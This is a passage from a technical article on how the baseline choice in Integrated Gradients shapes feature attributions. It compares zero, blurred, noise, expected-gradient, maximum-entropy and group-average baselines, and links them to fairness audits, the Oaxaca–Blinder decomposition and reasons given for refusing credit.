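The predictions are identical in all three rows, but the second applicant's income counts in their favour in two of them and against them in the third. This difference comes entirely from moving the zero point. Dividing by σ does not change the attributions because the weight grows by the same factor. A user who wants to compare a standardised input with an income of £0 can set the baseline to (0 − 35)/15, or about −2.33, which restores the attribution of 5 for the first applicant.

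Haug and colleagues tested baselines on five tabular datasets by replacing the most highly attributed features with noise and measuring how much the predictions worsened. On average, a constant baseline such as zero was competitive with one based on a sample of training data. But they had standardised all the continuous features, so for those features zero was the training mean. The result therefore gives some support to average-like baselines but is little evidence about zero in raw units. They coded categorical features as integers, so in datasets such as COMPAS a zero vector combines average values for some features with an arbitrary category for others.

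### Paths through regions without data

Even if zero is a possible value for each feature, an input with every feature at zero may be unlike anything in the training data. IG uses the model's gradients along the whole path from the baseline to the input. Training only constrains the model where there are examples, and elsewhere its output depends on the architecture and on chance details of training. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a path from zero whose early part lies outside the data.

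Suppose two models of income agree wherever there is data, which is above £15,000. Model A's output rises by 0.1 per £1,000 at every income. Model B's output does the same above £15,000 but is flat at 1.5 below it. At £50,000 both output 5. From a baseline of £0, income gets an attribution of 5 in model A and 3.5 in model B, although no test on realistic applicants could distinguish the models. From a baseline of £35,000, income gets an attribution of 1.5 in both.

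With several features, credit can also shift between them without changing the total, so a completeness check would not detect the shift. If a model has a bump in an empty region beside the path, its slope there can add to one feature's attribution and subtract equally from another's.

Sundararajan and colleagues speculated that the Shapley–Shubik method could produce artifacts for a similar reason, and the same objection can be made to IG's straight-line path.

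A realistic baseline reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The midpoint between two ordinary photographs is a double exposure, which is unlikely to be in the training set. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* notes that interpolated images generally fall outside the training distribution. An all-zeros baseline adds to the problem because the path often starts outside that distribution too. Goh and colleagues call a black image a statistical outlier for most pretrained image models, though they say the same of random noise.

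### A test in particle physics

Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*, compared an all-zeros baseline with averages over real alternatives on a problem where physicists expect certain features to matter. They simulated about a million particle collisions and trained a small network to distinguish a signal, the production of two hypothetical heavy quarks, from a background of ten known processes that leave similar traces in a detector.

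An all-zeros baseline is a poor choice for collision data in raw units because some features cannot be zero, an angle of zero is a specific direction, and an all-zeros vector does not correspond to a physical event. After standardisation, zero would represent an average event, but an average of collisions need not be physically possible either.

As alternatives, they sampled about 20 events from each background process, computed IG from each of these 200 baselines and averaged the attributions, weighting the ten processes either equally or by how often they occur. They repeated this for 5,000 signal events and averaged again to rank the features. Then they trained new networks using only the top k features from each ranking.

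Both averaged baselines ranked the features better than the all-zeros baseline did. Networks trained on their top k features were more accurate and more sensitive to the signal until k reached about 15, and performance levelled off at around 12 features. The all-zeros baseline also failed to rank highly two features that the physicists expected to matter, the momentum of a detected lepton and the missing energy. All three baselines ranked the sum of the momenta transverse to the beam first.

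The study is good evidence that the zero baseline gave a less useful ranking for this task, but weaker evidence that it misdescribed the network. Retraining tests which features help a new model, and these may differ from the features the original model used, especially when many features carry overlapping information. The study also tried removing features from the original network and found no clear pattern, which it attributes mostly to this overlap. The comparison changes both the baseline values and the number of baselines, since it sets a single baseline against an average over 200. Both zero and the equally weighted average also ranked jet masses among the top five features, although these masses hardly separate signal from background.

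### Where zero works

Zero is a sensible baseline when it means that something is absent, as it does for the count of a word in an email, the dose of a drug or the number of previous convictions. Ancona and colleagues give the example of an investor who puts $100,000 into an asset that returns 1.05 times the money and $1,000 into one that returns 10 times. With a baseline of investing nothing, the attributions are $105,000 and $10,000, which add up to the investor's entire final capital. In the chemistry model of Sundararajan and colleagues, setting an atom's one-hot features to zero can also represent the atom's absence. Setting a person's age to zero does not represent absence in this way, because everyone has an age.

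An all-zeros baseline is also easy to reproduce. It requires no random sampling and no access to the training data, which may be confidential, so two teams with the same model and preprocessing will get the same attributions. A constant baseline also tends to need fewer gradient evaluations to converge than an average over many baselines.

In some networks IG from zero is cheaper still. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, study networks without biases whose units use ReLU or similar functions. (ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.) Multiplying the input of such a network by any α ≥ 0 multiplies its output by α, so f(αx) = αf(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to xᵢ and dividing by α shows that the gradient at αx equals the gradient at x. The gradient is therefore constant along the line from zero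 to the input, and the integral reduces to

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x;0) = x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

For example, f(x₁, x₂) = max(2x₁ − x₂, 0) outputs 5 at (3, 1). Its gradient there is (2, −1), so the attributions are 6 and −1, which add up to 5.

The right-hand side is a simpler method called gradient times input. In ordinary networks it can violate completeness, but here it equals IG exactly and takes one gradient evaluation instead of dozens or hundreds. The speedup is most valuable when a developer penalises attributions during training, because they must be recomputed at every step. Hesse and colleagues cite a report that using ordinary IG for this made training thirty times slower.

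Removing the biases reduced accuracy surprisingly little in two applications. However, it restricts the model by forcing the logit at the zero vector to be 0. If the data are standardised, a lender's model would therefore have to give the average applicant a 50% chance of defaulting, even if only one applicant in ten defaults. The network also has no biases to offset a shift in the data, so the developer must decide what zero represents before training.

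## What other baselines have been proposed, and has testing found a best one?

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to the all-zeros baseline, which differ in how they represent a missing feature. Testing has not found a best one. Most tests remove features from an input and measure how the prediction changes, so their results depend on what replaces the removed features.

### Altered and random images

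A single-colour baseline gives no attribution to pixels of that colour. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares four image baselines that might avoid this.

The maximum-distance baseline replaces each pixel with the valid value farthest from it. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel of 0.3 becomes 1 and a pixel of 0.8 becomes 0. Every pixel differs from its baseline by at least 0.5, so no pixel gets zero attribution just because it matches the baseline. But the baseline looks like a harsh negative of the photograph, with the outlines of objects still visible, so it hardly represents missing information. It also gives some almost identical pixels opposite baselines. A pixel of 0.49 has a baseline of 1 and a pixel of 0.51 has a baseline of 0, so they differ from their baselines by −0.51 and +0.51. If the model responds to both pixels in the same way, their attributions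 have opposite signs.

One proposed baseline is a blurred copy of the image, which represents missing information as a loss of fine detail. Each baseline pixel is a weighted average of the pixels around it, so a pixel in an even patch of sky barely changes and gets little attribution, while edges get a lot. If the model recognises an object by its overall colour, which blurring preserves, the explanation will tend to miss this. The user also has to choose how strongly to blur.

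A uniform noise baseline sets each pixel to a random value from the valid range, as if a missing pixel could have any value. Some of these values will happen to be close to the real ones, and those pixels get little attribution, which leaves speckles in the explanation. Averaging the attributions over many random baselines removes the speckles, but pixels can still get no attribution because of their colour. In a linear model, for example, the average equals IG from the mean of the noise, which is mid-grey, so mid-grey pixels still get zero attribution.

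The fourth option adds Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise to the input. If the noise is weak, the baseline is still recognisably the same picture. Averaging over many draws creates another problem, because the noise is as often positive as negative. In a linear model, every feature's attributions therefore average to 0, apart from small effects of keeping the pixels within the valid range. In a non-linear model, the attributions add up to the average drop in score that the noise causes, which measures the prediction's sensitivity to noise.

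### The data mean and expected gradients

Using the mean of the training data as the baseline treats a missing feature as if it had its average value. The mean is easy to compute for any kind of data, and it equals zero once the data are standardised. However, it may not resemble any real case. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* raises this problem for weather and climate models. Its test case is Lorenz-63, a system of three equations that meteorologists use as a standard example of chaos. The system circles one of two lobes and occasionally switches to the other, so its average state lies between them.

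Expected gradients, which the article on image baselines credits to Erion and colleagues, uses real examples instead of their average. It computes IG from many baselines drawn from a distribution D, usually the training set, and averages the results:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x;D)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

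To estimate this, the software draws a training example x′ and a random number α between 0 and 1. It computes the gradient at the point a fraction α of the way from x′ to the input, then multiplies it by the difference between the input's and x′'s values for the feature. It repeats this with new draws of x′ and α and averages the results. The attributions add up to the model's output at the input minus its average output over D. For a given number of gradient evaluations, the estimate is less precise than IG from one baseline, because the samples are spread over both the path and the distribution.

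In a linear model, expected gradients gives the same attributions as the mean baseline, but in a non-linear model it can give a non-zero attribution to a feature at its mean value. For f(x) = x² with the baselines −1 and +1, an input of 0 gets an attribution of −1 from expected gradients and 0 from the mean baseline.

Averaging can also cancel out positive and negative attributions. If a feature raises the output relative to half of the training examples and lowers it by the same amount relative to the other half, its attribution is 0, the same as if the model ignored the feature.

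The user still has to choose D. Payne, Patrick and Fernandez point out in *Visualizing and Generalizing Integrated Attributions* that the whole training set is only one choice. They average gradients over a region around the input and let the user set its radius. On photographs, radii of 1, 500 and 2,000 gave noticeably different explanations. Their basic formula averages the gradient without multiplying by the change in the feature, so its values need not add up to a difference in the model's output.

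### Inputs that leave the model undecided

A black image looks empty to a person, but a model may treat it as evidence for some class. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, therefore defines missing information from the model's point of view. Entropy measures how evenly a classifier spreads its probabilities p₁, …, p_K over K classes:

$$H=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\log p_k .$$

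The entropy of a model's predicted class probabilities is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when all K classes are equally likely. Tan's baseline is the input with the highest entropy. To find it, Tan starts from some input and repeatedly changes it in the direction that raises the entropy. The result does not depend on the input being explained, so one search per model is enough.

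However, many inputs can produce the same maximum entropy, and the entropy rule does not favour any of them. For example, if the output of the linear model with weights (2, 1) is a logit, the baselines (0, 0) and (2, −4) both give a probability of 0.5, but they rank the two features in opposite orders for the input (3, 1).

A classifier with two classes is undecided at its decision boundary, where both classes have a probability of 0.5. Morasso and colleagues recommend using the boundary point closest to the input as the baseline, provided that it lies among the training data.

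Their search starts at an input and computes the model's probability p for one class. It then moves a fraction |p − 0.5| of the way towards a random example of the opposite class, so at p = 0.9 it goes 40 per cent of the way. If this overshoots the boundary and p falls to 0.2, the next step goes 30 per cent of the way towards a random example of the first class. The search stops when p is close enough to 0.5. Because each step moves towards a real example, the search tends to find parts of the boundary that lie among the data. Repeating it gives several boundary points, and the user picks the nearest.

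The user can shrink the steps over time to keep the search from going round in circles. Morasso and colleagues argue that the search must reach the boundary because the step size is zero only there. This shows that the search cannot stop anywhere else, but it can still stall before reaching the boundary if the steps shrink too fast.

A linear model shows what the nearest boundary point does to the attributions. With f(x) as the logit, the nearest point is x − w f(x)/Σₖwₖ², and IG gives

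$$\mathrm{IG}_j=f(x)\,\frac{w_j^2}{\sum_k w_k^2}.$$

For the input (3, 1) in the example, the baseline is (0.2, −0.4) and the attributions are (5.6, 1.4). All the attributions have the same sign as f(x). Morasso and colleagues regard consistently positive attributions as an advantage because the signs are easier to interpret. But the formula also prevents any feature from counting against an approved loan applicant. Even heavy debts get a positive attribution, because the nearest borderline applicant has heavier ones.

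The formula also gives every input the same split, here 80 per cent for feature 1 and 20 per cent for feature 2, so the shares contain no information about the individual. The split depends on the units too, because they determine which boundary point is nearest. If we record feature 1 in units a tenth of the size, 3 becomes 30 and the weight falls from 2 to 0.2. The predictions stay the same, but feature 1's share falls from 80 per cent to about 4 per cent.

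Morasso and colleagues tested their search on four artificial datasets with two classes each. On the two datasets with two features, the search found the same boundary as SplineCAM, which computes the boundary exactly. This is good evidence that the search works, but it does not show that the nearest boundary point gives the most useful explanation.

### A contrasting real input

A user can choose a real case as the baseline instead of trying to represent missing information. Mamalakis and colleagues did this in a 2023 study that *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* summarises. They trained a network to predict the global mean temperature from a map of a year's temperatures, then explained its prediction for 2022 with three baselines.

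Three baselines gave different attribution maps for the same network's prediction of 15.4 °C for 2022. With a baseline of zero, the attributions explained why the network predicted 15.4 °C rather than 0 °C, and covered broad areas of the tropics and subtropics. With the average climate of 1850–1880, they explained why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period, and highlighted land and mid-latitude oceans. With the year 2025, they explained why 2022 was 0.3 °C cooler, and were small everywhere.

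Using a contrasting case as the baseline is also helpful because IG gives no attribution to features that the two cases share. If a lender compares a refused applicant with an approved one who has the same income, income gets no attribution, which is right because it cannot explain the different decisions. However, the explanation depends on which approved applicant the lender picks.

In a language model, the baseline can be a contrasting prompt. Suppose a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". The user can take "The key to the cabinet" as the baseline and apply IG to the logit for "are" minus the logit for "is". The prompts differ in one word, so at the input layer only that word gets any attribution. Deeper in the network, the vectors for later words also differ, because they contain information from "keys" or "key". Applying IG to these vectors can help locate where the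 model stores whether the subject is singular or plural.

The two prompts must have the same number of tokens, the pieces of text that the model processes, so that each position has a counterpart. The attributions explain only the contrast between the prompts and not, for example, why the model predicts a verb at all. Sarpong and Commey call attribution for large language models largely an open problem, partly because a prompt can produce different outputs on different runs and because it is unclear whether to explain parts of words, whole words or documents.

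A user can also build a baseline from activations inside the network. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, do this for concepts such as stripes. They train a linear classifier on the activations in one layer to distinguish images that show the concept from images that don't. The classifier supplies a direction v that points towards the concept. For an image with activation vector a, the baseline is a − λv, where λ sets how much of the concept to remove. This baseline treats only the concept as missing and keeps everything else about the image the same.

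This baseline depends on the example images and on λ, and the resulting activations may not match those of any real image. Schrouff and colleagues also tried black, white and maximum-entropy baselines, and they expect the best choice to differ between applications.

### Removing the highest-ranked pixels

Judging baselines by eye, according to which explanation best highlights the object, can mislead. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows this with handwritten digits whose top-left corner had been altered to reveal the answer. The network relied heavily on the corner, and expected gradients correctly highlighted it. But a simple edge detector, which ignores the network, produced a picture of the digit that looks like a better explanation.

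The article therefore also used ablation tests, which remove the pixels with the highest attributions and measure how far the model's output falls. A faster fall suggests that those pixels mattered to the output. The tests covered 1,000 correctly classified photographs and replaced the removed pixels with either mean values or blurred versions of themselves.

Expected gradients with training images and uniform noise beat most of the other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them. In a second test, which removed a box around the centre of each explanation, all the baselines did about equally well and only slightly better than random attributions, perhaps because the main object in a photograph is usually in the middle.

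The article gives several reasons not to choose a winner from these results:

- Each method used 500 samples, but averages over many baselines need more samples to settle than a single baseline does.
- The strengths of the blur and the Gaussian noise were somewhat arbitrary.
- The pixels around a removed pixel reveal much of what it contained.
- A partly erased photograph is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall because the image is strange rather than because the removed pixels were important.

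It also raises the possibility that uniform noise would do better if the test replaced pixels with noise, as Goh and colleagues' test did.

Of these evaluations, Tan's is the most closely built around one baseline, maximum entropy. It replaces the removed pixels with that baseline and gives a higher score the more the model's entropy rises. Even so, the maximum-entropy baseline did not always score best. On a simple network for handwritten digits, it had the highest average score, 0.321, compared with 0.274 for the training mean, 0.272 for zero and 0.131 for maximum distance. On a convolutional network, it scored 0.511, below blurring (0.517) and zero (0.531). The highest score there, 0.542, went to a simpler version of the maximum-entropy baseline with the same value at every pixel.

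### Why each baseline can win its own test

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) studied two popular versions of the ablation test. The deletion test replaces features one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and adds up the model's outputs after each step. A low total is good because it means the output fell early. The insertion test starts with only replacement values and restores the real features in the same order, so a high total is good.

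For a linear model, the replacement values in a deletion test determine which IG baseline scores best. Replacing feature j with bⱼ lowers the output by wⱼ(xⱼ − bⱼ), which is the feature's IG attribution from the baseline b. The output summed over the deletions is lowest when the largest falls come first, so ranking features by IG from b gives the best possible score, whatever b is.

For example, given the model with weights (2, 1) and the input (3, 1), IG ranks feature 1 first with the baseline (0, 0) but feature 2 first with the baseline (2, −4).

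| Replacement values in the deletion test | Total for the ranking from (0, 0) | Total for the ranking from (2, −4) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 + 0 = 1 | 6 + 0 = 6 |
| (2, −4) | 5 + 0 = 5 | 2 + 0 = 2 |

Each baseline scores best when the test uses its values as the replacements. Both results are valid, since each ranking matches how much the replacements lower the output.

Picard and colleagues prove that when the test replaces features with zero, IG from zero ties for best with other methods that rank features by weight times value, such as gradient times input. They also consider a test that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each feature. The best ranking then depends only on the weights, and they conclude that the plain gradient is optimal. However, their proof has a sign error. The noise raises each feature by 0.5 on average, so the total is lowest when the features with the lowest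 weights go first, which reverses the gradient's ranking. The gradient's ranking would be best if the test subtracted the noise. Their main point still holds, because changing the replacement changes which explanation is optimal.

They found the same instability in a standard photograph classifier. Across 11 kinds of replacement and 14,000 explanations, the deletion test ranked attribution methods such as IG and SmoothGrad very differently depending on the replacement. The study did not compare different baselines for IG. The insertion test gave more stable rankings, but about 80 per cent of its score came from images that were very unlike the training data, so its stability may mainly reflect how the network handles strange images. Most of the deletion test's score came from fairly normal images.

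A good replacement should remove information and still leave an image that the model can handle normally. None of the common replacements did both well, and those that removed more information produced stranger images. Most were also not neutral, since the network confidently assigned a class even to images made up entirely of replacement values.

Filling the gaps with realistic content from an image generator does not solve this. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that distinguishes huskies from wolves only by whether there is snow in the background. If the test removes the snow, the generator will generate snow there again, based on the rest of the picture.

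One proposed baseline is an image optimised until all the activations entering the network's last layer are zero, so that only the layer's constant terms affect the output. This image removed more information than the common replacements while staying closer to the training data. It also looks very different from one network to the next, which suggests that no single image is neutral for every model.

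### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can test baselines without removing features if they already know the right explanation. Tan built small artificial datasets in which only some features determined the label, trained networks to 100 per cent accuracy on them, and computed IG from every possible constant baseline. The explanations came closest to the right one when the baseline was near the point of maximum entropy.

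However, the design of the test favoured a baseline between 0 and 1. The features in Tan's examples were 0 or 1, and the known answer gave full credit to the relevant ones whatever their values. IG gives no credit to a feature that equals its baseline, so a baseline of 0 or 1 fails whenever a relevant feature has that value. A baseline in between avoids this failure.

For real handwritten digits, Tan did not know the correct attributions, so he used a weighted vote of 17 attribution methods instead. The best baselines were again close to maximum entropy. But the vote included IG itself, and Tan set the weights with an ablation test, so the earlier problems affect this evidence too.

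Arras and colleagues compared baselines on CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark of artificial images with known answers. According to Morasso and colleagues, an average image or average colour worked better than a zero baseline, which gave poor and unreliable results. This is clear evidence against using zero for images, but weaker evidence about which of the more sensible baselines is best.

Geoscientists went further in a 2022 study by Mamalakis and colleagues, also described in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*. They generated data from a known formula, a sum of separate functions, one for each input, so that they knew what each input contributed. These contributions still depend on a baseline. If the formula is f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂), the contribution of x₁ relative to a baseline b is f₁(x₁) − f₁(b₁), which equals f₁(x₁) only when f₁(b₁) is zero. Knowing the formula therefore lets researchers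 calculate the correct contributions for any given baseline, but not decide which baseline is right.

The Lorenz-63 study makes the same point with equations that include interactions. Higgs and colleagues trained a network to forecast the system a short time ahead. They then calculated three kinds of reference explanation from the equations rather than from the network: one for plain gradients, one for methods such as gradient times input, and one for methods with an explicit baseline, such as IG and SHAP.

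Each type of method agreed best with its own reference. For the two types of attribution method, the sizes of the attributions correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 when method and reference matched, excluding one variant, and at 0.19 to 0.33 when they did not. The study treats each reference as a ground truth only for the type of method it was built for. It used the mean state as the baseline throughout, so it does not rank baselines for IG.

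Researchers have studied baselines less for tabular data, which matters most for fairness. The main comparison, by Haug and colleagues, relied on replacing features with noise, so it has the same weakness as the tests on photographs.

### Judging a baseline by the question

The tests are circular. To check whether a baseline represents missing information, a tester removes information from the input, which requires already having decided what missing information looks like. Retraining the model on the altered data helps in part, because the altered inputs then resemble the data it was trained on. But the tester still has to choose what replaces the removed information, and the result describes the retrained model, which may use different features from the original.

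Sarpong and Commey reply that it is a mistake to search for a single correct baseline, because each baseline corresponds to a different question and should produce different attributions. The three temperature maps from Mamalakis and colleagues support this view, since we wouldn't expect the reasons why 2022 was warmer than the nineteenth century to match the reasons why it was cooler than 2025. In the same study, IG and a version of SHAP gave almost identical results when they used the same baseline, so the choice of baseline mattered more in that case than the choice of method.

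Even if this reply is right, some baselines are wrong for a given question. Suppose a lender's model refuses applicants with a negative logit, and a refused applicant with a logit of −1 asks why they were not approved. If the average applicant has a logit of −0.5, the average is the wrong baseline, because the model would refuse that applicant too. The attributions would add up to −0.5 and explain only why this applicant scored below the average. A suitable baseline must have a positive logit, which anyone with access to the model can check.

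More than one baseline may fit the user's question. The average approved applicant, the approved applicant most similar to the one being explained, and an applicant who only just passes all have positive logits, but they can give different attributions. A user can narrow the question further, or compute attributions from all three baselines and see which conclusions hold for all of them. Even a baseline that fits the question can give attributions that depend on how the model behaves in regions where it had no training data.

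Sarpong and Commey are less consistent in their advice on images. They write that a zero baseline is almost always wrong and that a blurred or average image is more appropriate, citing the article that tested baselines on 1,000 photographs. That article shows why a black baseline can mislead, but it does not name a best baseline.

Their more useful proposal is a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. The item on baselines requires authors to state whether they used zero, an average, a blurred image or something else. Authors who average over many baselines should also name the distribution and the number of samples. Other items cover the output being explained, how features are grouped, the number of steps on the path and the numerical error. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* likewise recommends choosing the baseline to fit the scientific question and reporting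 it with every attribution.

For a loan model, one line would cover most of this: "We attribute the approval logit relative to the mean of 20,000 approved applicants in the training data, using 300 steps, with a completeness gap below 1 per cent."

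## What does it mean to use a group's average as the baseline?

A group's average makes the attribution a comparison with a typical member of that group. For a woman who has repaid a loan, a lender could ask why her score differs from that of:

- the average applicant
- the average woman, who represents her own group
- the average man, who represents another group
- the average man, or the average woman, who also repaid.

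The last comparison holds the true label fixed. The label records whether she repaid, so a lender has it for past loans but not for a new application. Holding it fixed matters when repayment rates differ between groups. If men default at a higher rate than women, the average man differs from the average woman partly because the men's average includes a larger share of defaulters. Popoola and Sheppard use a separate average for each combination of group and label in GCIG, their training penalty.

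The linear model with weights (2, 1) and no constant shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose the groups are the same size, half of each group has a positive label, and the averages are (0, 0) for group 0 and (1, −2) for group 1. The table gives the attributions for someone in group 1 with features (3, 1), a positive label and a score of 7.

| Average used as baseline | Values | Output at baseline | Attributions |
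|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | (0.5, −1) | 0 | (5, 2) |
| Own group | (1, −2) | 0 | (4, 3) |
| Other group | (0, 0) | 0 | (6, 1) |
| Own group, positive label | (2, −1) | 3 | (2, 2) |
| Other group, positive label | (1, 1) | 3 | (4, 0) |

People with a positive label already score 3 on average, so the last two rows have only 4 points to divide.

The population average is the average of the group averages, weighted by group size, so it mostly reflects the majority group. If group 0 made up 90 per cent of the population, the baseline would be (0.1, −0.2) and the attributions would be (5.8, 1.2), close to those from group 0's average.

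Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, use a hiring example to show why the baseline matters for fairness. A removals company's model recommends hiring every man and no woman, and 90 per cent of applicants are men. When a man is compared with the average applicant, being male gets an attribution of only 0.1, because his value for that feature is 1 and the average is already 0.9. The attribution is 1 when he is compared with the average woman and 0 when he is compared with the average man. Merrick and Taly argue that the person asking for an explanation should choose the reference sample deliberately instead of accepting the software's default.

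### Comparing average attributions between groups

Auditors often average the attributions within each group and compare the results. In a linear model with a common baseline b, the average attribution to feature j in group g is wⱼ(m_gⱼ − bⱼ), where m_g is the group's average. Subtracting group 0's average attribution from group 1's gives

$$w_j(m_{1j}-b_j)-w_j(m_{0j}-b_j)=w_j(m_{1j}-m_{0j}).$$

The baseline cancels, so any common baseline gives the same difference between the groups' average attributions. In the example, this difference is 2 for feature 1 and −2 for feature 2, which add up to 0 because both groups have an average score of 0. The model therefore treats the groups equally on average, even though one feature favours group 1 and the other favours group 0. *Does a Fair Model Produce Fair Explanations?* (Yang and Howe, 2024) likewise reports that average attributions can differ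 between groups even when a model's outcomes are fair.

If we instead use each group's own average as its baseline, then b = m_g and the average attribution is wⱼ(m_gⱼ − m_gⱼ) = 0 for every feature in both groups.

| Baseline | Average attributions, group 0 | Average attributions, group 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) for everyone | (0, 0) | (2, −2) | (2, −2) |
| (5, 5) for everyone | (−10, −5) | (−8, −7) | (2, −2) |
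| Each group's own average | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The last row would stay the same if we multiplied the weights by 100. The zeros follow from the choice of baseline, so they aren't evidence that the model treats the groups alike. The removals company is an extreme case because each person's value for sex equals the average for their group, so sex gets an attribution of 0 in every individual explanation as well as on average. Own-group baselines are still useful for questions about differences within a group, such as why one woman scores lower than most other women.

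In a non-linear model, attributions from a group's own average need not cancel. Their average total is the group's average score minus the score of its average member. But they do cancel, for any model, if the baselines are the group's actual members. Swapping the input and the baseline reverses the sign of the change in each feature and leaves the average gradient along the line the same, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x;x')=-\,\mathrm{IG}_j(x';x).$$

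Averaging over all pairs of members includes each pair in both directions, and every feature's average is therefore exactly 0.

Some auditors average the absolute values of attributions, which prevents this cancellation. The result then depends on how much people vary within each group. Suppose each group's average is used as its baseline in a linear model. If men's incomes are twice as spread out as women's, the average absolute attribution to income is twice as large for men, even if both groups have the same average income. Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations as Bias Detectors*, warn that the way auditors aggregate explanations can amplify differences between groups or smooth them out.

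### The Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition

We can also use one group's average, m₁, as the input and the other's, m₀, as the baseline. In a linear model, IG then attributes wⱼ(m₁ⱼ − m₀ⱼ) to feature j, the same difference as before. Economists have used this quantity since 1973, when Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately published a method for studying pay gaps.

The Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition fits a linear regression to each group, with a constant α_g and weights β_g. It then splits the gap in average outcomes into two parts:

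$$\bar Y_1-\bar Y_0=\underbrace{\sum_j \beta_{0j}(m_{1j}-m_{0j})}_{\text{explained}}+\underbrace{(\alpha_1-\alpha_0)+\sum_j m_{1j}(\beta_{1j}-\beta_{0j})}_{\text{unexplained}}.$$

The explained part of the pay gap comes from differences in the groups' characteristics, and the unexplained part comes from differences in how those characteristics translate into pay. Suppose men average 12 years of experience and earn £10 an hour plus £1 for each year, while women average 8 years and earn £10 an hour plus £0.50 for each year. Men then average £22 an hour and women £14. At the women's rate, the men's four extra years are worth £2, so £2 of the £8 gap is explained and £6 is unexplained.

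If one model scores both groups, the constants and weights are the same for both, so the unexplained part of the gap in average scores is zero. But a gap can be explained without being justified, as in the removals company's model, where sex "explains" the entire gap between men and women. Economists usually leave group membership out of the characteristics, so unequal pay for equal characteristics appears in the unexplained part.

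The formula above values the difference in experience at the women's rate. At the men's rate, the explained part is £4 instead of £2. Economists call this dependence on the choice of rate the index number problem, and they have no agreed solution. *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017) decomposes the racial gap in log wages using the weights estimated for Black workers. Other economists use the average of the two groups' weights, an average weighted by group size, or the weights from a regression on both groups together.

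The choice of reference group can change the sign of the explained part. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) compared hospital deaths among male and female intensive-care patients in 139 subsets of one dataset. Switching the reference group reversed the sign of the explained or unexplained part in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data.

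Many of these reversals could be noise. Only 2 of the 27 and 19 of the 76 were significant at the 5 per cent level, and even a reversal they count as significant can include one uncertain estimate. In their main example, the death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. Differences in the patients' condition on admission accounted for +2.1 points with women as the reference and −0.7 with men, but the second figure has a standard error of 1.1. Their advice to report both versions is sensible whether or not the reversals are noise, since it takes little work and stops an analyst from reporting only the more convenient one.

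*Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (Koh, 2026) extends the method to any pair of models, including neural networks. Turning group 0 into group 1 takes two changes, replacing the people and replacing the model that predicts their outcomes. The effect of each change depends on which comes first, so Koh averages over both orders. For linear models, this means using the average of the two groups' weights. In the pay example, experience is then worth £0.75 a year, which explains £3 of the gap and leaves £5 unexplained.

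Koh then divides the explained part among the features by switching them from one group's values to the other's, one at a time, and averaging over all orders. During the switching, a record combines values from a person in group 0 with values from a person in group 1, so Koh pairs people across the groups to make their features as similar as possible overall. In simulations with non-linear relationships, the method was more accurate with machine-learning models than with linear regression. The method does not remove the index number problem, because giving the two orders equal weight is itself a choice. Quintero and colleagues object that averaging can hide that the two versions have opposite signs.

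When both groups share one model, Koh's explained part is the whole gap in average scores. IG between the two group averages can miss this gap if the model is non-linear. For example, let f(x) = x², where x is 0 for everyone in group 0, −1 for half of group 1 and +1 for the other half. Both groups have an average x of 0, so IG from one average to the other gives 0, although their average scores differ by 1.

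### Reference samples in fairness audits

In *Explainability for fair machine learning*, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) use Shapley values to divide the gap between two groups' average predictions among the features. They compare each person in both groups with the whole population, then subtract one group's average attributions from the other's. In a linear model, the result for feature j is wⱼ(m₀ⱼ − m₁ⱼ), which is again the explained part of the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition.

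They tested this on the Adult dataset, where a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. They retrained the model to suppress the influence of sex, and the contribution of sex to the gap fell to zero. But the contributions of marital status and relationship rose, and the gap barely changed, from 0.193 to 0.184. The original and retrained models made the same prediction for more than 98 per cent of the test cases. Someone who checked only the attribution to sex would have missed the remaining gap. Begley and colleagues' method accounts for it because the attributions must add up to the full gap.

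That safeguard works because everyone is compared with the same reference sample. If the auditors had compared each person with their own group, the attributions would have added up to 0 for any model. More generally, whoever chooses the reference sample can use it to hide a disparity.

*Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) uses Shapley values both to define group unfairness and to test which features contribute to it. On census income data, it identifies age, working hours and marital status as sources of unfairness between men and women.

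### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders can already choose between two averages when they explain why they refused credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a rejected applicant is entitled to the specific reasons. In the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the rule, *Comment for 1002.9* describes two acceptable ways to select reasons from a credit score. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or it can use the average of all applicants instead. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results.

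For a linear score, either method is equivalent to computing IG from an average and reporting the most negative attributions, but the two averages can give different main reasons. Suppose a scorecard has two factors and a pass mark of 75.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
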